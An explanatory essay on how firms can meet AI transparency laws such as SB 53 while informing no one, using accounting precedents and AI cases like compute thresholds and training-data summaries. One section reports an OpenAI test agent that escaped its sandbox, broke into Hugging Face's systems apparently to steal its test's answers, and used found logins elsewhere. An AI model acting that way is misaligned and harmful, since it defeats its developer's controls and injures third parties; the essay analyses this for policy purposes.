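# How companies can comply with AI transparency laws without informing anyone, and how to draft against it

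## What AI transparency laws require and what makes a disclosure useful

AI transparency laws require companies that develop AI models to publish information about those models or give it to a government office. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws since 2024. The laws cover safety plans, test results, training data and serious incidents, and they impose the heaviest duties on developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. The three states mostly let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the company must publish its decision and keep to it. The value of these laws therefore depends on what companies put in the documents.

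The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The two statements below are invented examples of attempts to meet that requirement.

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework, using rigorous methods that reflect industry best practice. We concluded that our safeguards are appropriate and that the model is suitable for release.

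> With the model's safeguards switched off, four virologists from an outside laboratory spent three weeks seeking its help with a dangerous pathogen. The model gave usable answers to 11 of 40 questions that the virologists consider hard to answer from published work. Our previous model gave usable answers to 4. Our framework sets the limit at 15. We did not test a version with extra training in biology, which would probably score higher.

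A reader learns from the first statement only that a company decided to release a model and then released it. The second gives the testers, the time they had, the score, the limit and a known gap in the test, and an outsider could challenge any of these. It is arguable whether the first would satisfy a court, because SB 53 requires a summary but does not specify how much it must contain.

### Creative compliance

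A company that chooses the first statement because it reveals nothing is practising creative compliance, which means keeping to a rule's wording, and so within the law, while defeating its purpose. The term comes from Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied creative accounting in Britain. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four responses to a tax bill. People can pay willingly, pay grudgingly, hide the money, or have lawyers restructure their affairs so that the tax no longer applies. British financial firms restructured bonuses in this way. They paid staff partly in shares, which were exempt from national insurance contributions (a payroll tax). When lawmakers extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine.

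Another of McBarnet's examples is directly about disclosure. The UK's Companies Act 1985 required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. It defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity capital or controlled the composition of the board. So a parent would set up a company with its bank. Each held half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes to the bank's one. The parent controlled the company, but the company was not legally a subsidiary, so its borrowing did not appear in the group accounts that investors read. Well-known companies routinely used such devices in the 1980s.

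Creative compliance can leave a reader uninformed even if every sentence in the disclosure is true and every required heading has text under it. It differs from three other ways of leaving a reader uninformed. A large developer that publishes no framework breaks the law. A developer that reports a test it never ran is lying, and SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that reports what its testers found, when they missed a dangerous ability, has made an honest error, and the statute exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

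These boundaries are less firm than they sound. McBarnet points out that the "compliance" in creative compliance is only a claim until a court rules on it, and that the claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. McBarnet's definition also involves an attitude, treating the law as material to work on, but a company without that attitude can publish an equally empty disclosure because its lawyer was nervous or it borrowed a template. Readers usually cannot tell why a disclosure is empty, so it makes more sense to judge the document than the motive.

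### What each law requires

The other two states based their laws on SB 53, which applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Broadly, those are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

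Developers must also publish a transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, for each new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report must list seven items: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company could fill in all seven without having run a safety test. Only large developers must also summarize their risk assessments.

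The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows this text closely but is stricter in places. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The New York act also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit.

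California's AB 2013, by contrast, concerns training data and applies to developers of generative AI of any size. The EU's AI Act is broader still. It covers all providers of general-purpose models and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can show that they meet these duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than those of any US state. The risks covered by the EU include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

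| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Website documentation on training data | 1 January 2026 | No penalty clause of its own |
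| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with a detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and an ownership statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
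| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; public summary of training content; for systemic-risk models, also evaluations, risk mitigation and incident reports | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU dates and fines come from the Act as adopted in 2024. The main penalty clauses in the three states' frontier laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report faces no fine under them. Even for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

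New York's law changed the most after passage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that added California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

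Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The staggered start dates in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which lists 2027 as the start for the state disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules. California added AB 1405 and SB 813 to its AI laws in the autumn, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised framework for auditing AI.

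Federal law could still override, or preempt, all of the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where it is preempted. In December 2025 a White House executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting standard that would displace them. According to Crowell & Moring, it is unclear whether courts would uphold such a standard without a clear delegation of power from Congress. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would preempt state laws for three years.

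None of this had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could displace them (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Klaassen and Klonick expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms, though a Democratic Congress might produce a federal standard.

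All of these laws combine rules and standards. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with the 10²⁶ threshold or the 15-day deadline. The content of a standard is settled afterwards, when a judge or regulator decides what "reasonable" or "misleading" meant in a particular case.

### Who the information is for

The California Legislature explained in the bill why it acted. Developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and the Legislature wanted government and the public to have "timely and accurate information." An empty document defeats that purpose. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The argument is good, but the flexibility of transparency mandates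 also leaves companies much room in what they write.

Regulators have the most direct use for the documents. In all three states the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, and there are already disputes over whether particular developers have complied with theirs. A company can visibly breach a limit of 15 correct answers out of 40, but it is hard to see how anyone would prove that it had broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

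Lawmakers also read these disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching bad policy and waiting leaves society exposed. On this view, lawmakers can use the disclosures as evidence when they write the next law, but only if the disclosures are informative.

Researchers need to know a test's method more than its conclusions. Another laboratory can repeat the test or compare two companies' models if the disclosure gives the number of questions, the testers' time and the state of the safeguards. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill also calls for machine-readable summaries, expressly to help outsiders verify claims about models.

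Disclosures reach court mainly when an attorney general sues, since the state frontier laws give injured people no right to sue over a bad disclosure. But these laws leave other legal duties and remedies intact, so a published claim about testing could become evidence in an ordinary fraud or injury case.

Customers, such as a hospital choosing between two models, would want to see each model's known failures and restrictions on use. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study behind SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expected transparency to advance competition as well as accountability and public trust.

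Incident reports go to the state in confidence, as do companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

### A test for whether a disclosure informs

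These readers want different things, but nearly all of them want to know whether a developer is careful, meaning that it looks for serious risks and acts on what it finds. A disclosure, even a true one, helps them judge this only if careful and careless developers would make it at different rates.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much a sentence is worth. Let *a* be the share of careful firms that would write it and *b* the share of careless firms that would. For a reader who starts at even odds, the two starting probabilities cancel and the rule reduces to:

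probability that the firm is careful, given the sentence = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose 95% of careful firms and 90% of careless ones would write that their methods are rigorous and reflect best practice. Among 100 firms of each type, 185 would write this, and 95 of those are careful. Reading the sentence therefore raises the probability that a firm is careful from 50% to 95/185, or about 51%. Now suppose 80% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones would report a result like the virologists' score. Then 90 firms would report it, 80 of them careful, and the probability rises to about 89%.

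Readers can also learn from what a firm leaves out. Because 20 careful firms and 90 careless ones would leave out the virologists' score, a firm that does so has about an 18% chance of being careful. This is one reason for a law to name the specific facts firms must disclose, since readers may not otherwise notice that one is missing.

The ratio of *a* to *b* determines how much a sentence should change the reader's odds, whatever the starting point. A sceptic who gave the firm only a 20% chance of being careful would move to about 67% on reading the score. Adding more weak sentences helps much less than it might appear to. Ten sentences, each with *a* at 95% and *b* at 90%, would together take a reader from 50% to 63% if they were independent, but they rarely are. The same legal department writes all ten, and a firm willing to write the first will usually write the rest, so all ten together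 tell the reader little more than one would.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to measure because nobody has a list of which firms are careful. The test is also narrow, since a release date is useful to a customer but is no evidence of care. Still, it focuses on the right thing, which is how hard a sentence is for a careless firm to write. The virologists' score is hard because the firm must either pay for the work or invent a result and risk a penalty. If lying carried no risk, the 10% would climb towards 80% and the score would become as uninformative as the claim of rigour. Copying can have the same effect without any lie, because careless firms can easily copy a phrase that once distinguished careful ones. The training-data documents filed under AB 2013 are an early place to look for this.

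## Staying outside the definitions: thresholds, new models and reportable incidents

Before a company writes a disclosure, it decides whether the law requires one. A transparency law covers only the companies, models and events that fit its definitions, so a company outside them can publish nothing and still comply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company that published nothing was exempt or broke the law.

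### How a firm gets outside a definition

McBarnet says that lawyers who practise creative compliance look for gaps in a statute, exemptions they can restructure a client's affairs to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. Precise wording helps them most, because it shows them what the client must change to avoid the rule. When the UK government proposed charging value added tax on domestic fuel, some university residences sold their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement, but the company now bought the fuel, paid the tax and reclaimed it, as commercial firms may, and then sold the hot water to the university. Water carried no value added tax, so the government collected no net tax on the fuel.

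Lawmakers usually respond by redrawing the definition, and firms then look for arrangements that fall just outside the new one. Financial firms did this when they switched from paying bonuses in shares to paying them in fine wine. So did companies that kept debts in entities outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. In 1989 Parliament broadened that definition to cover any entity in which the parent had a "participating interest" and over which it actually exercised control. Legislators deliberately left these terms undefined, so that lawyers would have less wording to exploit. Companies then formed 50-50 joint ventures, claimed that neither partner exercised control, and left the venture's debts out of both partners' accounts.

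Enforcement can also give companies an argument for leaving things out. In the Argyll case of 1981, UK authorities successfully prosecuted directors for including in their group accounts a company that they effectively controlled but had not finished buying. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the statutory definitions. Firms later cited the case and the statement to argue that the law required them to leave out a subsidiary that fell just outside the definition.

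A firm that falls outside a definition has not necessarily tried to avoid it. Picciotto (2005) argues in *Constructing Compliance* that people often sincerely disagree about what a rule requires. When Picciotto informally asked friends and colleagues what employees may deduct from their taxable income, even tax researchers gave significantly different answers.

### Two accounting thresholds: Enron and Lehman

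Enron's accounts show how little money it can take to meet a threshold. In the 1990s, American accounting practice let a company leave a special-purpose entity (a company set up for a single deal) out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled it and put in at-risk equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Loans could supply the other 97%, and the sponsoring company could guarantee them.

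In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out its partner in an investment fund called JEDI for $383 million without bringing JEDI's debts into its accounts. Chewco, an entity run by an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, made the purchase. The Powers report, a 2002 report by a committee of Enron's board, traced Chewco's money.

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Barclays loan, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
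| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| Barclays "equity loans" through two shell entities | $11.4 million |
| Kopper | About $0.1 million |

The test required about $11.5 million of outside equity (3% of $383 million), the sum of the last two rows. But Barclays required $6.6 million of cash as security for its equity loans, and that cash came from JEDI. This left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3%, so Chewco had failed the test from the start. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added $628 million of debt to its balance sheet for 2000 and cut its profits for 1997 to 2000 by a total of $405 million.

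Chewco therefore broke the rules and was not creative compliance. But if Barclays had gone without its $6.6 million of security, and an outsider had run Chewco, Enron could have lawfully kept the same debts out of its accounts, and investors would have been no better informed.

American standard-setters replaced the test in 2003 with one based on who would bear most of an entity's expected losses. They also presumed that equity below 10% was too little. Some banks then sold small notes to outside investors who agreed to take most of the expected losses, and so kept very large entities off their balance sheets.

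Lehman Brothers used a different threshold to remove debt from its balance sheet for a few days at a time. Banks often borrow cash through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities and promise to buy them back. They normally record a repo as a loan. But under the accounting standard, a repo could count as a sale if the bank gave up effective control of the securities, and a bank kept control only if it received enough cash to buy replacements. Guidance suggested that about 98% of the securities' value was enough. In what it called Repo 105 transactions, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. The cash covered only about 95% of the securities' value, so Lehman recorded a sale and no debt.

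Shortly before each quarter ended, Lehman used the cash to repay other debts, which shrank its balance sheet. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again and bought the securities back. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, calculated the effect in a 2010 report. At the end of May 2008, Lehman reported about $328 billion of net assets and $27.2 billion of equity, a leverage ratio of 12.1. Repo 105 had removed about $50 billion of assets, and with those added back the ratio would have been 13.9.

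Investors were watching that ratio closely, and Lehman told them it had fallen. No American law firm would confirm that the transactions were true sales, so Lehman ran them through London, relying on an English firm's opinion. Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had met the accounting standard. The standard-setters removed the cash test in 2011.

### Computing power

Nobody has shown that an AI developer has planned a training run around a legal threshold in this way. But SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations can fail even if no developer tries to avoid it.

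The California Legislature closed one obvious way around the compute threshold by counting the operations used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stop the first run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning and treat the model as exempt.

The text is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, because it does not mention the computing that went into the large one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered some distilled models. SB 53 also counts only the computing used for training. Many models do better when they use more computing on each question, but that happens when people use the model, so it does not count towards the threshold.

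The larger difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models that it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by the company's chief science officer, and was reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

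The comparison with the threshold depends on whether Anthropic counts operations as the statute does. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification that the figure covers all later training, including reinforcement learning. So the models appear to fall below the threshold on California's method of counting too, at least if distillation adds nothing to the count.

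Some of SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company that has trained even one frontier model is a frontier developer, and Kaplan said only "most", so some of Anthropic's models may exceed the threshold. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, and it encourages companies to report incidents involving other models without requiring it. Anthropic could apparently have released most of its 2026 models without a transparency report and still complied with SB 53. It was publishing system cards long before any law required them, but a less willing company with equally efficient methods would have no duty to publish them for such models.

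Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that one of Anthropic's largest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If so, Anthropic could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in SB 53. The law covers only models trained with more than that, so any further gain in efficiency would put a model with the same dangerous abilities outside it.

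Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) warned about this in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a few weeks after the governor signed SB 53. They also pointed out that the threshold excluded the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, those models were far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and to users trying to bypass their safeguards.

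Outsiders have little chance of checking whether a model exceeds the threshold, because SB 53 does not require developers to state in their transparency reports how much computing they used. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his reason, which was that leading models use about 100 times as much computing. Four days later, Kaplan's figure implied that the gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models.

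Sacks also argued that a low threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. That objection is fair when a computing threshold is the only test, but it is weaker against SB 53, which reserves its costly duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. If California lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵, a smaller company would mainly have to publish the seven basic items and report serious incidents.

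But California cannot change the number quickly. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Late amendments removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and the Legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The same amendments excluded models below the computing threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

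### When an update counts as a new model

SB 53 also requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but it does not define the phrase. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so in practice the developer writes the definition.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued that the update should have led to new published safety tests. According to the group's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework promises an evaluation when an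 update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model still applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

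The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it, and Google's replies are known here only through the group that was criticising it. The comparison of scores is also a little unfair, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% without Deep Think mode. In November 2025, Google had announced a score of 45.1% for the earlier Deep Think. A high score on abstract puzzles also does not show that a model has become more useful to someone building a weapon.

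Even if the underlying model had not changed, Google's answer is still hard to reconcile with its framework. The framework's wording is about capabilities and performance, and a rise from 45.1% to 84.6% looks material in any ordinary sense. If Google did run further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate without publishing anything a reader could examine.

It is harder to say whether Google also owed a transparency report under SB 53. That depends on whether Google had substantially changed the model, by a test that Google writes, and on whether training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. In the same month, OpenAI also had a dispute with critics over the wording of its framework.

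### When a company decides whether the law covers it

The scope of New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, depends on facts that only the employer knows. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotion. They must commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates.

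The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and the city's regulations define this narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can conclude that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone about that conclusion.

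In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, to test what a job seeker could find out. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one and decided, rightly or wrongly, that it fell outside the definition. The paper's title is its term for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing, or a city inspector with only a web browser, cannot tell compliance from violation.

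The state comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement and published its findings in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. Few candidates could have known enough to complain, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline failed to reach the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

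The violations are only potential, because a missing notice proves a violation only if the employer was using a covered tool. But the gap between one case and 17 suggests that the low number of known violations reflected the department's checks more than employers' behaviour.

SB 53 could produce the same uncertainty. If a large developer releases a model without a transparency report, the model may have needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or the developer may have judged it only a minor update. California does not require the developer to publish either conclusion. But an omission is more likely to attract questions, as Google's did, because there are far fewer frontier developers than New York employers, and researchers and journalists watch each release closely.

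### Which incidents companies must report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Shortly before passing the bill, the Legislature limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Singer and Phillips-Robins called the result a high bar for reporting, well above those in earlier drafts and in the version of New York's RAISE Act then awaiting signature. They thought it would spare companies some work but might leave governments less able to deal with future harms.

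The narrower definition can miss incidents like one at OpenAI in July 2026. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states described it in a letter to the company on 3 August, drawing on public reporting. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent that ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and the agent was not supposed to have internet access.

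The agent exploited a software flaw to get out. It then spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to its own test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The agent also used four logins it had found online to get into four other services. OpenAI worked out that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

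Most people would call this a serious safety incident. Under SB 53's definition, the answer is much less clear.

| What SB 53 makes reportable | How the reported facts compare |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | The letter describes a model breaking into other companies' systems, and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The letter mentions nothing near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
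| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agent, but the letter mentions no injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last category is the most likely to apply because it does not require any harm. A regulator could argue that it applies because the agent defeated a control that OpenAI had placed on it, and OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not escape. A lawyer for the company could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, that the episode arose from an evaluation of exactly this kind of skill, and that stealing an answer key did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Both readings seem reasonable, and no court has ruled on what the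 words mean.

The letter does not settle the matter, because it does not mention SB 53. California's attorney general did not sign it, and those who did referred to consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter also does not mention any report by OpenAI to California. The public might not know of one, because incident reports are confidential. OpenAI might also have covered the episode in its confidential summaries of internal risks.

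OpenAI did disclose the intrusion publicly, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted stricter cybersecurity rules and a requirement that developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the magazine that the new duties might be needed but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

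The request suggests that OpenAI saw a gap in the law. It is weaker evidence about the definition of an incident, because the proposal was mainly about monitoring. But monitoring also affects reporting, because the 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and in this case another company discovered it first.

### Redrawing a definition after a few weeks

California has already widened the scope of another of its AI laws. The California AI Transparency Act requires companies that make generative AI systems to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio the systems produce, and to offer a free tool that detects those labels. The act originally applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. On 30 September 2026, a few weeks after it took effect, California enacted SB 1000, which immediately removed that threshold.

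Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for television, films, games and similar entertainment, which now covers only video games without user-made content. The law firm does not suggest that any company kept its user numbers down to stay exempt. Like the computing threshold, a user threshold can leave out systems that lawmakers care about even when no company is practising creative compliance.

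SB 1000 also added new limits on companies' duties. Until 2029, it exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, with a $50,000 penalty for companies that falsely claim the exemption. It requires no label for a "minor modification", such as cropping an image or changing its colours. If a customer licenses a system and alters it so that it no longer complies, the company that made the system must act within 72 hours, but only if it knows about the change. The law does not require the company to check for such changes, so it can avoid having to act by not checking.

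## Vague summaries and boilerplate

When a law requires a company to "describe" or "summarize" something, the company can often write boilerplate that would fit any other firm just as well. California's training-data law, AB 2013, has produced the clearest examples in AI so far, because it required developers to address the same twelve topics by the same date, 1 January 2026.

### Why general wording is safer

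Specific statements are risky for the company that makes them. If a developer writes that it downloaded four named collections of books, authors know whether to sue, rivals know where to find the same books, and a regulator that finds a fifth collection can prove the statement false. A statement that the developer uses "publicly available data" is useless to all three.

Vague wording can cost a developer far less than a copyright claim. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty under that law at $2,500 per violation. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Nobody knows how a court would count violations of AB 2013, but reaching that sum would take 600,000 of them. The paper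 concludes that a developer may rationally prefer breaking the disclosure law to publishing facts that expose it to copyright or privacy claims.

Many AI companies cannot fully trace where their scraped or purchased data came from, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic settlement resets balance of power for content creators*. Such a company can describe its data only in general terms unless it investigates the data first.

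Law firms help spread the same wording among companies. About seven weeks before the deadline, Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) offered developers a questionnaire and a template. According to another law firm's note, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), many developers seem to have waited for the leading companies to file and will probably copy their approach. Once most of an industry uses the same phrases, a company that gives more detail stands out, and its lawyers will ask what it gains from the extra detail.

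### Risk factors and workforce disclosures

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have faced this choice since 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring most of them to describe their main risks in their annual reports and told them to avoid listing risks that could apply to any company. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. Over that period, boilerplate increased and specific detail declined. Three topics, one of them risk factors, accounted for nearly all the growth in length and much of the change in wording.

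Investors still learn something from risk factors. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that riskier companies listed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports that contained more of these.

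When a company reuses the same text each year, a change in the wording can be informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' reports with their own earlier ones. Shares in companies that had changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. An investor who bet against those companies and bought shares in the ones that kept their wording would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models predict. This profit was possible because few investors had compared the documents. Readers of AI disclosures could try the same comparison, but they would need to keep the old versions themselves.

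The SEC's "human capital" rule, adopted in August 2020, is closer to AB 2013 because it imposes an open-ended duty to describe. Companies must describe their workforce if the information is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. The description must include the number of employees, which companies already had to report, and any measures or objectives that the company focuses on in managing them. The SEC chose not to define human capital and specified no other figures, although some investors had asked for turnover and pay. A company can therefore leave out its staff turnover by saying that its managers do not focus on it. Batish and colleagues (2021), in *Human Capital Disclosure*, read early filings under the rule and judged most of them boilerplate, although some companies explained their approach well.

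### The twelve items in AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to post "a high-level summary of the datasets" they used, and it lists twelve items the summary must include. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in fewer than 300 words.

| Item in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer |
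|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers; it names none of them |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems to understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points (a range is enough) | Trillions of tokens, the fragments of text or other content that a model processes |
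| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Some "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | No direct answer, though some data comes through partnerships |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Some data may |
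| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, without identities) | Some data may |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| 11. When it first used the datasets | 2021 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

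OpenAI gives definite answers mainly to the last three items, and even the date of first use is puzzling. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it was clearly training models on datasets before 2021. The date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers, and OpenAI gives a single year for all the datasets used to train them.

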